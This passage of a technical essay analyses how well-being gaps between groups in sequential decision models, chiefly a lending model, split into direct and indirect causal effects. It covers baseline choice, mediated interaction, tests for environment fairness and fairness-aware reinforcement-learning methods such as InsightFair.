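It makes little sense to ask how much of this persistence comes from each factor. With r and m at 1 and gamma at 0.5, the indirect total is 8. Setting b to 0 lowers it to 5.33, a reduction of 2.67. Setting k to 0 lowers it to 2.67, a larger reduction of 5.33, because score-based lending also affects the present reward. The two reductions add up to the full 8, yet setting both b and k to 0 still leaves 2.67. Part of the gap disappears when either factor is set to 0, so adding the reductions counts that part twice.

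Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. Classical physics can answer this because separate laws give the force from mass and the force from charge, and the forces add up. Within a single round of the linear model, the contributions of the reward bonus c and the lender's favouritism mh also add up, so removing one lowers the reward gap by the same amount whatever the size of the other.

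The product bk is more like the case in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (Northcott 2006), where genes and environment jointly produce a trait in one organism. Philosophers and biologists widely accept that neither deserves particular credit, because their effects are so entangled. Northcott adds that one factor may still account for more of the *variation* across a population. Similarly, if many towns had the same b but lenders with very different values of k, differences in k would explain why gaps last longer in some towns than in others, but they would not show how to divide the gap in any one town.

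When every coefficient is known, the linear model's total gap can be split into four terms, one each for the inherited state gap, h, d and c. In World C, for example, the indirect total of 8 consists of 4 from the starting gap and 4 from d. But this split assigns no share to k, b or ρ, which apply equally to both groups and still determine how large the other terms become. In general models, it is harder to determine whether the effect through states can be separated from the effect through decisions, and doing so requires finer path splits.

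### "Inherited" since when?

An inherited gap is the gap that exists when the analysis begins, so starting from a different round can shift part of the blame from the lender to history.

Suppose a lender gives group z1 one unit more at every score (h = 1), in an environment that treats the groups alike (c = d = 0), with r = m = k = 1, b = 0.5 and ρ = 0. The groups start level, but because loans raise later scores, the state gap grows to 0.5, then 0.75, and approaches 1. An analyst who studies this lender from the first round finds no inherited gap, so the lender's favouritism accounts for the whole well-being gap. If the analyst arrives much later, the same rule has already produced an inherited gap of about 1. With gamma at 0.5, the well-being gap from then on is 6, and about 2.67 of it (44%) is due to the inherited gap, in the sense that it would vanish if the scores were equalised on the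 day the analyst arrived.

*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) provides a real example, a field experiment on how discrimination builds up over two rounds of job applications. The researchers sent US employers fictitious applications with names that signalled the applicant's race. In figures they gave in 2024, inexperienced applicants with distinctively white names were 13 percentage points more likely to get a callback than those with distinctively Black names. The difference was 4 points among applicants with some experience. But experience raised the callback rate by 10 points, and discrimination in the first round had made it harder for Black applicants to get experience. About half of the total discrimination in the second round came through this difference in experience.

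The difference in experience counts as something applicants bring with them if the analysis starts with the second round, but as a result of employers' decisions if it starts with the first. A study of the second round alone would have missed half of the discrimination that Bohren and colleagues measured. They ask researchers to state which earlier decisions their analysis includes.

In the experiment, too, the difference in experience is a product of decisions and environment, because it depends on both discrimination in callbacks and the number of vacancies in the local market. Bohren and colleagues find that the later effect is smaller where vacancies are either few or plentiful. A rough calculation shows why. The 13-point difference was a 90% increase, which implies callback rates of about 14% and 27%. Suppose that employers discriminate equally in every market, every callback leads to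 a job, and each vacancy is an independent chance. With one vacancy, the difference in the probability of getting experience would be 13 points. With five vacancies it would be about 26 points, and with twenty only about 4, since nearly everyone would find something.

In their other experiment, someone else made the earlier decision. Bohren and colleagues used a language model to write recommendation letters for the same résumés under male and female names, then asked hiring managers to rate the applications. The managers assigned wages 21% higher to men with letters written for men than to women with letters written for women. When the letters were the same, the differences in wages and hiring shrank and were no longer statistically significant. For the hiring manager, nearly the whole gap is indirect and comes from the environment, although for whoever writes the letters it results from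 a decision that responded directly to gender. The d in one decision-maker's model may be the h in another's, so the line between environment and policy depends on whose decisions are being studied.

### When only the decisions are left

Deng and colleagues identify one case in which any well-being gap comes entirely from the decisions. In this case, the environment satisfies dynamics fairness, which means that Z has no direct arrow to the reward or to the next state, and there is no inherited state gap.

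The same holds in the linear model. With c and d at zero and no state gap at the start, the first reward gap is mh. The next state gap is bh, the one after that is (ρ + bk)bh + bh, and every later gap also has h as a factor. If the lender stops using group membership, h is zero, so every gap is zero and the groups stay level on average. In the last example, both conditions hold in the first round. With gamma at 0.5, the well-being gap from that round onwards is 3.33. All of it is indirect, and all of it would disappear if h were zero.

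The environment still affects the size of the gap. If loans had no effect on later scores, the same favouritism would produce a gap of 2 instead of 3.33. Deng and colleagues' phrase "completely attributed to the decisions" therefore means only that there would be no gap if the lender did not use group membership. Whether causing a gap makes the lender morally or legally responsible for it is a separate question.

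For the attribution to hold in general, the condition on inherited gaps must also require the groups to start with the same *distribution* of states, not just the same average. Deng and colleagues suggest measuring historical inequality by the difference between the groups' average states. That is enough in a linear model, but it may not be enough when a lender uses a cut-off score. Suppose everyone in z0 has a score of 2, while half of z1 has 0 and half has 4, so both groups average 2. A lender who approves everyone with a score of at least 3 approves half of z1 and nobody in z0, without using group membership.

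A 2024 lending simulation by Deng and colleagues shows how much a small starting difference can matter. In one version, the environment was fair and the two groups started out differing at only two of the five credit scores. One group had 35% of its people at the middle score and 25% at the next score up, and the other group had the reverse. The state gap still grew under an algorithm that had to make the same decisions for both groups. Deng and colleagues attribute this growth to the initial difference and to chance in the environment.

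## Why do the two parts change with the baseline group and the policy?

In the linear model of the lender, the direct effect is the bonus c at every score and loan. In most other models, the direct effect depends on the scores and loans at which the analyst measures it. Deng and colleagues use the scores and loans of z0, which makes z0 the baseline group. Using those of z1 is just as valid and can give a very different split of the same gap. The lender can also change the split by changing its decisions, even if the environment stays the same.

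### Two splits of one gap

Suppose the analyst treats state and decision as one block, so that both always come from the same group. (Taking them separately allows many more splits: Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2014), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, count 24 for two intermediate variables when one affects the other.) There are then four average rewards to consider. Write R10 for the average when the reward rule treats the group as z1 but its scores and loans are those of z0, and R00, R01 and R11 for the other combinations. In the logistic model, with all three weights at 3 and the intercept at −2.5, the averages are:

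| | Scores and loans of z0 | Scores and loans of z1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rule treats the group as z0 | R00 = 0.076 | R01 = 0.971 |
| Reward rule treats the group as z1 | R10 = 0.622 | R11 = 0.998 |

The gap is R11 − R00 = 0.923. An analyst can get from R00 to R11 by changing the group label first, or by changing the scores and loans first:

- with baseline z0, direct = R10 − R00 = 0.547 and indirect = R11 − R10 = 0.376
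- with baseline z1, direct = R11 − R01 = 0.028 and indirect = R01 − R00 = 0.895

Pearl gives both versions in the same theorem, and the parts add up to the total in each. But the direct share is 59% in one and 3% in the other, even though both describe the same world. The S-shaped curve explains the difference. With the scores and loans of z0, the group is near the bottom of the curve, so a better label raises its outcome a lot. With those of z1, it is already near the top, where a better label can add almost nothing.

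The next table gives the direct share for the same weights and intercepts as before.

| Each weight | Intercept | Direct share, baseline z0 | Direct share, baseline z1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.5 | 31% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 34% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 36% | 30% |
| 3.0 | −2.5 | 59% | 3% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 91% | under 1% |
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 95% | under 1% |

The baseline matters little when the weights are small and the curve is nearly straight, but with large weights it decides the result.

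This undermines Deng and colleagues' conclusion from the second set of weights that a dominant direct effect suggests the inequality comes mainly from the environment. With z1 as the baseline, the same reasoning would attribute nearly all of the inequality to states and decisions. A direct effect above zero is still evidence that the reward rule uses group membership, but its share of the gap doesn't show how much of the inequality the environment is responsible for.

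The shares do measure how much of the gap would close, and how much would remain, if someone made the reward rule neutral for one round while scores and loans stayed as they are. If the new rule treats everyone as it used to treat z1 (levelling up), z0 rises to 0.622 and a gap of 0.376 remains. If it treats everyone as it used to treat z0 (levelling down), z1 falls to 0.971 and a gap of 0.895 remains. These remaining gaps are the two indirect parts, so a direct share of 59% means that levelling up would close 59% of the gap.

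Changing the baseline can even reverse the sign of the direct effect. The earlier reward rule gives 2 more to z1 than to z0 at low scores and 2 less at high scores. If 70% of z0 and 30% of z1 have low scores, the direct effect is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 with baseline z0, as before, but 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8 with baseline z1. The same rule would therefore appear to favour z1 with the first baseline and z0 with the second.

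The direct effect has the same sign for every baseline when the rule favours the same group at every value of the mediator. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021) compares deaths among confirmed cases in China and Italy in early 2020. Italy had the lower death rate in every age group but the higher rate overall, because its patients were older. The direct effect of moving from China to Italy, with patients' ages held fixed, is an average of the differences within age groups. These are all negative, so the direct effect is negative whichever country's age mix the analyst uses as the baseline, although its size depends on that choice.

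### Mediated interaction

The two direct effects differ by an amount called the mediated interaction:

mediated interaction = R11 − R01 − R10 + R00

The mediated interaction is the direct effect with baseline z1 minus the direct effect with baseline z0. In the logistic case it is 0.028 − 0.547 = −0.519. It differs from zero only if Z changes the scores or loans and also changes how much they affect the reward. Daniel and colleagues note that choosing between the two splits amounts to assigning this interaction to the direct or the indirect effect.

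Interaction also explains the reversed subscripts in Deng and colleagues' theorem. Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, notes that critics often fault Pearl's formula for needing two opposite directions, and attributes this need to interaction. If the analyst measures both effects from z0 to z1, starting from R00 each time, the total is the direct effect plus the indirect effect plus the mediated interaction. For the lender, this is 0.547 + 0.895 − 0.519 = 0.923. In Zhang and Bareinboim's simulation, the two effects were each −0.80 but the total was only −0.006, because the mediated interaction was about +1.59.

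Adding a term qZA to the linear model's reward equation makes each unit of lending worth q more to z1 than to z0. The direct effect becomes c plus q times the baseline group's average loan. If c is 1, q is 0.5 and the average loans are 3 for z0 and 5 for z1, the direct effect is 2.5 with baseline z0 and 3.5 with baseline z1. The mediated interaction is q times the decision gap, or 0.5 × 2 = 1. q is a property of the environment, while the decision gap, kΔ + h, depends on the lender's policy and the groups' scores. As with bk, there is no natural way to divide their product between the environment and the lender.

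One solution is to report it separately. Gao, Li and Luo (2022), in *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, set out a four-way decomposition that they credit to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. The analyst first picks a reference level for the intermediate variables, such as "no loan". The total effect is then the sum of:

- the controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing the group label when everyone is at the reference level
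- the reference interaction, which is the change in that effect when scores and loans move from the reference level to those of z0
- the mediated interaction
- the pure indirect effect, which is what z0 would gain from having z1's scores and loans under a reward rule that still treats it as z0

The direct effect with baseline z0 is the sum of the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction. The direct effect with baseline z1 also includes the mediated interaction. *Causal mediation analysis*, a 2025 guide for practice and policy, still describes the same four components.

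### A loan that helps only one group

In the logistic case, the mediated interaction is negative because a better label and better circumstances partly substitute for each other. The interaction would be positive if each were useless without the other.

Suppose a loan pays for a market stall. A stall earns 1 if someone in z1 runs it and 0 if someone in z0 does, because customers avoid stalls run by z0. Let A be 1 for an approved applicant and 0 for a rejected one, and ignore scores. Earnings are then R = Z × A, where Z is 0 for z0 and 1 for z1. The lender approves 40% of z0 and 80% of z1, so average earnings are 0 in z0 and 0.8 in z1, a gap of 0.8.

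With z0 as the baseline, the direct effect is 0.4, which is what z0 would earn from its current loans if customers treated it like z1. The other 0.4 of the gap is indirect. With z1 as the baseline, the whole 0.8 gap is direct, because more loans would earn z0 nothing while customers stay away.

Suppose the lender raises z0's approval rate to 0.8 while the customers stay the same. Nobody in z0 earns more as a result, so the gap is still 0.8, but it is now entirely direct under either baseline. The next table uses "no loan" as the reference level, and its top row adds a lender that rejects everyone in z0.

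| z0's approval rate | Gap | Direct and indirect, baseline z0 | Direct and indirect, baseline z1 | Reference interaction | Mediated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 and 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

With baseline z0, the direct effect equals z0's approval rate, which the lender chooses. More generally, the policy helps set the weights in the direct effect's weighted average, because a new policy changes decisions immediately and states in later rounds. This matters especially for software lenders that are still learning, because their policy may change between estimates.

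A change of policy produces a trend that looks like a worsening environment. With gamma at 0.9, the long-run gap is 8. If the lender keeps approving 40% of z0, half of that gap is direct. If it raises the rate to 80% from the second round on, the direct part is 0.4 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6, or 95% of the gap.

Using z1 as the baseline doesn't remove the problem, because the direct effect then equals z1's approval rate. If the lender cut that rate to 0.4, the gap and the direct effect would both fall to 0.4. The customers would be as prejudiced as before, but fewer people in z1 would have stalls.

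The example also gives another reason to doubt Deng and colleagues' reading of the indirect part as a loss to the disadvantaged group. When z0's approval rate is 0.4, the indirect part is 0.4. The formula uses z1's reward rule, so this is what z1 would lose if it had z0's approval rate. Giving z0 as many loans as z1 would not raise z0's income, so the pure indirect effect, which measures that gain, is zero.

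### Choosing a convention

Analysts can choose the baseline to suit the question, average the two splits, or report the interaction.

Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2019), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher*, argue that the research question should guide the choice of split. In their view, the existence of two splits exposes an arbitrary assumption in the original question, that the total consists of two effects that do not interact, rather than a weakness of the method. If a researcher assumes there is a direct effect and wants to know whether there is also an indirect one, they recommend measuring the direct effect first, which for the lender means baseline z0. If the direct effect is in doubt, they recommend the reverse order. If the aim is only to describe the effect, they recommend presenting both splits.

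For discrimination, there is a good case for baseline z0, because someone in z0 who complains of unfair treatment is asking what would have happened with their own record and a different group label. Levelling up is also the more likely remedy. But an analyst who accepts that the groups differ in scores and loans, and asks whether the reward rule adds anything, should use z1. In the logistic case, the answer is 0.547 for the complainant and 0.028 for the analyst. Publishing only one figure hides how much the answer depends on the wording of the question, and someone could choose the wording that blames the environment or clears it.

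The choice of policy matters as well as the baseline. In nonlinear systems, Pearl advises holding the intermediate variables at values that represent "the target policy under analysis". A lender that plans to approve 80% of z0 should therefore use the direct effect at that approval rate, which is 0.8, rather than the present direct effect of 0.4. For questions about a particular reform, Nguyen and colleagues recommend estimating the effect of that reform itself, without requiring such effects to add up to the total. In the market-stall example, more loans alone would add nothing for z0, fair customers alone would add 0.4, and both together would add 0.8.

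Averaging over the two baselines treats the groups symmetrically, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them. It assigns half of the mediated interaction to the direct effect and half to the indirect effect. In the logistic case the direct effect becomes 0.287, or 31% of the gap, and in the market-stall example the split is 0.6 and 0.2. Daniel and colleagues show that, with one intermediate variable, the averages equal the effects in a particular randomised experiment. We can picture the average direct effect as the effect of changing a group's label when a coin toss decides which group's scores and loans it has.

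Averaging the two splits hides how much they disagree. The average direct share is 31% when the splits give 59% and 3%, and a similar 34% in the model with small weights, where they nearly agree. Daniel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how much the averaged effects vary. The average may also not match the effect of any reform that anyone could carry out. In the market-stall example, no change to z0's loans alone would give z0 a gain of 0.2.

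Reporting the interaction keeps the most information. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, observe that researchers often treat the interaction term as a nuisance, and argue that it can be informative. In the market-stall example, with "no loan" as the reference level, the four-way decomposition attributes the whole gap to interaction in every row, which correctly shows that it takes both loans and prejudiced customers to produce the gap.

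The four components still depend on the choice of reference level. Gao and colleagues write the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction as functions of that level, while the mediated interaction is the same at any level. If the reference were "everyone gets a loan", the controlled direct effect in the market-stall example would be 1 instead of 0. With z0's approval rate at 0.4, the reference interaction would be −0.6 instead of 0.4.

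Interaction also depends on the scale. Plečko extends his method to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an outcome and the probability of its absence. On that scale the logistic model has no interaction. With weights of 3, the gap is 9 under either baseline, of which 3 is direct and 6 indirect, so the direct share is a third. This doesn't solve the problem for the well-being gap, which is a sum of expected rewards. The same log-odds gap of 9 is a reward gap of 0.923 when the intercept is −2.5 and only 0.076 when it is 2.5.

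Plečko proposes testing whether the interaction is zero, and using the simpler split if it does not differ significantly from zero. This is a sensible way to check whether the choice of baseline matters for a given dataset, but it does not show that the direct effect would stay the same if the policy changed. With weights of 3 and an intercept of −4.5, the two baselines give exactly the same split, with a direct effect of 0.171, an indirect part of 0.807 and a mediated interaction of zero. If z0's scores then caught up with z1's while the decisions about z0 stayed the same, the direct effect with baseline z0 would rise to 0.635 under the same reward rule.

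## How can one test whether the environment treats the groups differently?

The size of a direct effect depends on the baseline and the policy, but if the reward rule ignores group membership, the effect is zero for every baseline and policy. A nonzero direct effect can therefore show that an environment is unfair. Deng and colleagues turn this into a test, apply it to the next state as well as the reward, and build a planning algorithm around it.

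### A criterion and a formula

Dynamics fairness rules out direct arrows from Z to the reward or the next state. In the linear model, this means that both bonuses for z1 (c in the reward rule and d in the transition rule) are zero. The data do not show these arrows directly, but by Theorem 2 of Deng and colleagues, the environment violates dynamics fairness if the natural direct effect of Z on the reward or on the next state differs from zero. The natural direct effect on the next state is the amount by which z0's average next score would change if the transition rule treated the group as z1 while its present scores and loans stayed the same.

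As before, the inference works in one direction only, so an effect of zero does not show that the environment is fair.

Theorem 3 shows how to compute both effects from ordinary records. For the reward, the formula is the weighted average that Pearl derived:

NDE_{z0,z1}(R) = Σ (E[R | z1, s, a] − E[R | z0, s, a]) × P(s, a | z0), summed over all states s and decisions a

As before, the bracket compares the groups at the same score and decision, and the last factor is the share of z0 found there. For the next state, S′ replaces R. Here is a made-up case with two scores:

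| Score and decision | Share of z0 | Mean reward in z1 | Mean reward in z0 | Next score, z1 minus z0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, rejected | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Low, approved | 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| High, rejected | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| High, approved | 0.3 | 9 | 7 | 10 |

The direct effect on the reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.7, and the direct effect on the next score is (0.1 + 0.3) × 10 = 4 points. Either effect alone is enough to show that this environment treats the groups differently.

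The proof that ordinary records are enough has three steps:

1. Sort the population by the score s and decision a that each person would have under z0. The nested average is then a weighted average, over these classes, of the reward that people would get with the label z1 at that s and a.
2. Ignore the sorting when computing each class's reward. The background variables behind the reward are independent of those behind scores and decisions, so a person's score under z0 carries no information about the luck that affects their reward.
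3. Replace interventions with observations. If Z, the score and the decision share no hidden causes with the reward or with each other, people who actually have z1, s and a get the same average reward as people whom we set to those values. Likewise, the observed share of z0 at each s and a is the share that would result from setting Z to z0.

In the linear model, the formula returns c for the reward and d for the next state. It therefore separates World A from World C: the direct effect on the next score is 0 in World A, where an old lead persists, and 2 in World C, where the transition rule keeps producing a new one. In World B it is also 0, because there the lender does the favouring. (All three worlds violate dynamics fairness through the reward rule, since c is 1 in each.)

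### Sixty-four simulated environments

Deng and colleagues tested the formula in 2024 in two simulators where they could set the unfairness. In Allocation, each group lives at a site with its own rate of incidents, such as rat infestations. Every round, a software agent allocates resources to the sites. A group's reward is minus the number of incidents the agent misses, minus the cost of the resources. If the agent deals with more than half of a site's incidents, the incident rate there falls by a fixed amount, and otherwise it rises. The other simulator, Lending, is the credit model with five scores.

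One pair of parameters controls how much the reward rule favours each group, and another pair does the same for the transition rule. In the test of the effect on the reward, the transition parameters were equal and each group's reward parameter took eight values between 0 and 0.5, which makes 64 environments. In the test of the effect on the next state, the reward parameters were equal and the transition parameters varied instead. In both simulators, the estimates were close to zero where the two groups' parameters were equal. They moved further from zero as the difference between the parameters grew, and their sign showed which group had the advantage.

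These conditions make the test easy. Both groups started with the same incident rate or the same distribution of credit scores, so people in one group had many counterparts in the other, and the experimenters knew every variable that mattered. The heat map shows the results as shades, with no cut-off for how far from zero an estimate must be to count as a violation. An analyst with real data would need both a cut-off and a measure of the estimate's uncertainty.

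### How an unfair environment can pass

Differences of +1 and −1 in two equally common states average to zero, so the environment passes the test even though people in z0 get less in one of those states because of their group.

Measuring effects within smaller groups can reveal differences in treatment that cancel out in the whole population. In the startup where opposite effects among younger and older applicants cancel, the direct effect among women alone is 3.6 percentage points, because somewhat more than half of the women are young. Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if it can be zero only when the other is zero too, and they prove that measures for specific subgroups are more powerful than the natural direct effect. For the lender, this suggests checking the bracket in the formula separately at every score and decision, although each comparison then includes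 fewer people.

Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, combine all these comparisons in a single test. Applied to the lender, it checks whether people with the same score and loan have the same average reward in both groups. The test statistic includes the average *squared* difference, so differences of +1 and −1 no longer cancel, and their average square is 1. In simulations, the test performed well with a few thousand observations. (The statistic adds the plain average difference to the squared one, and this sum is zero if every difference is exactly −1, so it is safer to look at both averages.)

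The test in Theorem 2 also uses only the *average* next state, and equal averages are not sufficient here, just as they were not for the groups' starting scores. Suppose everyone starts with the same score, and a loan then adds 10 points to the score of each borrower in z0, while half of the borrowers in z1 gain 30 points and the other half lose 10. The direct effect on the next score is zero, but a cut-off 20 points above the starting score would admit half of z1's borrowers and none of z0's.

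Only the average reward matters to the well-being gap, because the gap is itself a difference between averages. For the state, a simple remedy when there are only a few possible scores is to compare the share of each group that reaches each score. The Lending simulator does this in effect, because its state is the group's whole distribution of scores.

Finally, the formula gives no weight to situations that z0 never reaches, such as the large loans mentioned earlier. Weighting by z1's shares would include those loans, but it would require data on what z0 earns from them, which do not exist.

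### How a fair environment can fail

The formula needs overlap, which means that both groups appear in the same states with the same decisions. A lender's own discrimination can destroy overlap. If a lender approves everyone in z1 with a score of 600 and rejects everyone in z0 with that score, no one in z1 with that score can be compared with someone in z0 who had the same score and got the same decision. Stricter separation of the groups therefore makes it harder to learn from the lender's records how the environment treats them.

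Even where the groups' scores don't overlap, a statistical model will produce an estimate by extrapolating. Suppose the reward is the square of the score in both groups, with equally common scores of 0, 1 and 2 in z0 and 3, 4 and 5 in z1. The best-fitting straight line through z1's rewards of 9, 16 and 25 predicts an average reward of −7.33 at z0's scores, while z0's actual average is 1.67. The estimated direct effect is therefore −9, although the same rule applies to everyone. Huber and colleagues note that an analyst can restrict their test to the cases where both groups appear. The restricted test has less power and leaves the other cases unexamined.

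A missing intermediate variable can also cause false alarms, because "direct" only means that an effect bypasses the recorded variables. Suppose the income from a loan depends only on the borrower's savings, z1 has 2 more in savings on average, and savings are unrelated to scores. If the lender records scores but not savings, income will differ by 2 on average between the groups among people with the same score and loan, and the formula will give a direct effect of 2. Adding savings to the state reduces the effect to zero. Whether an environment has dynamics fairness therefore depends partly on what the analyst includes in the state, and an inherited difference in savings can look like a biased reward rule.

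Hidden common causes of scores and rewards are harder to deal with. Suppose a borrower's drive, U, raises both, and z1 gets 2 extra points of score:

- S = U + 2Z
- R = U

The reward here depends on neither group membership nor the score. But at any given score, borrowers from z0 have 2 more units of drive than those from z1, because they reached that score without the extra points. The formula therefore gives a direct effect of −2, and the environment appears to favour z0. If the reward rule instead favours z1, with R = U + 2Z, the reward equals the score for everybody, so the formula gives zero and the test misses the unfairness.

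Huber and colleagues' test has the same ambiguity, except that they assume exact cancellations like the last one do not occur. A rejection may mean there is a direct effect, a hidden common cause of the intermediate variables and the outcome, or both. They applied the test to two randomised experiments, one on therapy for maternal depression in Pakistan and one on information about social norms in Saudi Arabia. It rejected in both, but we cannot tell from this which assumption failed.

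Kwon and Roth (2024), in *Testing Mechanisms*, avoid this problem by considering people who would get a loan whichever group they belonged to. If Z affects income only through loans, changing their group cannot change their income, whatever hidden traits they have. Nobody can identify these people individually, but their existence limits the patterns that can appear in the data. A pattern outside those limits shows that Z also affects income in some other way. In the Saudi experiment, Kwon and Roth concluded that the information did not work entirely through sign-ups to a job-search service. They also give lower bounds on how far the data depart from the assumption that there is no other route. The method requires Z to be as good as random. In its basic form, it also requires that a change of group never moves some people towards a loan and others away from one.

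### InsightFair

Deng and colleagues put their test to use in InsightFair, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, meaning one that learns a policy from the rewards that follow its decisions. It extends PETS, an algorithm from 2018 that fits several models of the environment to data and plans by simulating sequences of decisions. InsightFair works like this:

1. It gathers initial data with a random policy and fits the models, using group membership as an input.
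2. It uses the formula in Theorem 3 to determine whether the environment has dynamics fairness.
3. Before each decision, it measures the difference between the groups' states. If the environment passed the test and the difference is below a threshold set in advance, it considers only plans that treat both groups alike. Otherwise, it can plan for each group separately.
4. It simulates many plans and ranks them by predicted return minus a penalty for the predicted well-being gap. It then generates new plans similar to the best ones, and repeats this several times.
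5. It carries out the first decision of the best plan, records the result, and plans again. From time to time, it refits the models and repeats the test.

(Anyone implementing this should follow the description in the main text, because the pseudocode in the appendix sets the fairness flag the opposite way. The pseudocode also subtracts the signed gap, which would favour plans that put z0 ahead, so the penalty should presumably use the gap's absolute size.)

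The 2024 experiments compared InsightFair with PETS, which ignores fairness, and two variants of PETS. Fair-A makes the same decisions for both groups, while Fair-S penalises differences between the groups' states. In Allocation with unfair dynamics, over five runs with different random seeds, InsightFair had a slightly lower average return than PETS and Fair-A but a much smaller well-being gap. Fair-S also reduced the gap, but it lowered the return by holding back the advantaged group. In Lending, InsightFair had the smallest gap and a comparable return, and Fair-A did worst.

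Deng and colleagues also ran experiments in fair environments where one group merely started ahead. In most rounds, InsightFair made the same decisions for both groups once their states were close. PETS treated them differently throughout.

These comparisons do not make clear how much the test contributes. Of the four algorithms, only InsightFair penalises the well-being gap, so it might have reduced the gap just as much without a test. In an unfair environment, the test result only allows the planner to treat the groups differently, which PETS does anyway. The test makes a clearer difference in fair environments, where it leads the planner to treat the groups alike. Deng and colleagues do not report the natural comparison, a version of InsightFair with the penalty but without the test.

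### Does closing the gap require using group membership?

Deng and colleagues conclude from Theorem 2 that, in an unfair environment, different treatment is "necessary to compensate the disadvantaged group" if the groups are to have equal long-run well-being. If different treatment means a policy that uses Z, the linear model is a counterexample.

In World A, the lender ignores group membership, the reward rule favours z1 by 1 (c = 1), and z1 stays 2 points ahead. If we let k, the lender's response to scores, vary, the reward gap in every round is 1 + (1 + k) × 2, which is zero when k is −1.5. The lender then lends 1.5 less for each extra point of score, so z1 gets 3 less in loans on average. This exactly offsets its bonus of 1 and the 2 it gains from higher scores.

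Few lenders would want this policy. Within each group, a borrower with one more point of score ends up 0.5 worse off, and high scorers in z0 lose out because of a bonus they never received.

The policy also works only while a state gap exists, because the lender uses low scores as a stand-in for membership in z0. If loans raise later scores, lending more to low scorers shrinks that gap. With b = 0.5 and gamma = 0.5, setting k to −2 makes the well-being gap zero, but z1 is 1 behind in the first round and 1 ahead in every later round. An analyst who started one round later would find a well-being gap of 2.

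If there is no initial state gap, a lender that ignores Z gives both groups the same loans on average, and the reward gap is 1 for any k. To close the reward gap, the lender must use group membership and give z1 one unit less at the same score (h = −1).

This last result depends on the bonus being the same for every loan. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a single round with two possible decisions. They work out when a policy can equalise the groups' expected outcomes at every value of the recorded traits, and when it can do so while treating the groups alike. The next table applies their conditions to people with the same score.

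| z1's outcome with and without a loan | z0's outcome with and without a loan | Policy that equalises the average outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 5 and 4 | Approve half of each group (both average 4.5) |
| 6 and 4 | 5 and 3 | Approve all of z0 and half of z1 (both average 5) |
| 10 and 8 | 5 and 3 | None |

Equal treatment can produce equal outcomes only if neither group does better under both decisions. If z1 gets 6 when approved and 4 when rejected, while z0 gets 5 and 3, z1 is ahead either way, so the lender has to use Z to equalize outcomes. If z1 instead gets 10 and 8, even using Z isn't enough, because approving everyone in z0 gives that group 5, while rejecting everyone in z1 still gives that group 8.

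In the earlier market-stall example, nobody earns anything without a loan, so a lender could equalise the groups by rejecting everyone, without using Z. Average earnings in z1 would fall from 0.8 to 0, and z0 would gain nothing.

Bian and colleagues use a stricter standard than closing the average gap. The lender with k = −1.5 fails it because z1 still gets 1 more than z0 at any given score. Whether a lender in an unfair environment must use Z therefore depends on whether the groups have different states, whether the unfairness varies with the decision, and whether the aim is equality on average or at every score. Whether the lender owes anyone compensation is a separate question.

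When no policy can achieve both kinds of fairness, Bian and colleagues look for compromises in which neither kind could improve without worsening the other. They then choose the one with the highest value to the decision-maker.

### Fair decisions in an unfair environment

Recent work on counterfactually fair reinforcement learning instead takes the environment as given and requires only that group membership make no difference to the decisions. In *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a policy counterfactually fair if, in every round, each person would have had the same chance of each decision as a member of the other group. Their comparison holds fixed the person's background variables and the past decisions about them.

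Removing Z from the policy's inputs is not enough, because Z also affects the scores. Wang and colleagues instead estimate the score each person would have in each group, and give the policy all these scores. In World A, where z1 is 2 points ahead, a z0 borrower with a score of 5 has the pair (5, 7), and so does a z1 borrower with a score of 7. The lender has the same information about both, so it treats them alike. The method also replaces each person's reward with an average of the estimated rewards under each group label. Any standard learning algorithm can then use the altered data.

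In the linear model, this means setting h to −kΔ, a deduction that cancels z1's lead in scores. The lender therefore has to know people's group to make group membership irrelevant. In World A, the decision gap falls from 2 to 0 and the reward gap from 5 to 3. The remaining 3 consists of the reward rule's bonus of 1 and the 2 that z1 gains directly from its higher scores.

Counterfactual fairness can also rule out compensation. When the groups' scores are equal and the lender sets h to −1 to offset a biased reward rule, every borrower's loan depends on their group, so the policy is not counterfactually fair.

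Estimating what someone's score would have been in another group requires strong assumptions. The 2025 method assumes additive noise, so a person who scores 10 points above what their group and history predict would also score 10 points above the prediction in the other group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that a person would have the same rank in either group. If the 30th percentile is 580 in z0 and 640 in z1, a z0 borrower with a score of 580 would have had 640 in z1. This assumption is weaker, but no data can confirm it, because nobody is observed in both groups.

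*PyCFRL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library for the 2025 method and tests it on simulated records of 500 people. The last column gives unfairness on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how often a decision would change if the person's group were different.

| Policy | Long-run reward | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Random decisions | −1.444 | 0 |
| Uses all variables, including Z | 8.606 | 0.407 |
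| Uses all variables except Z | 8.588 | 0.446 |
| Counterfactually fair method | 7.358 | 0.042 |

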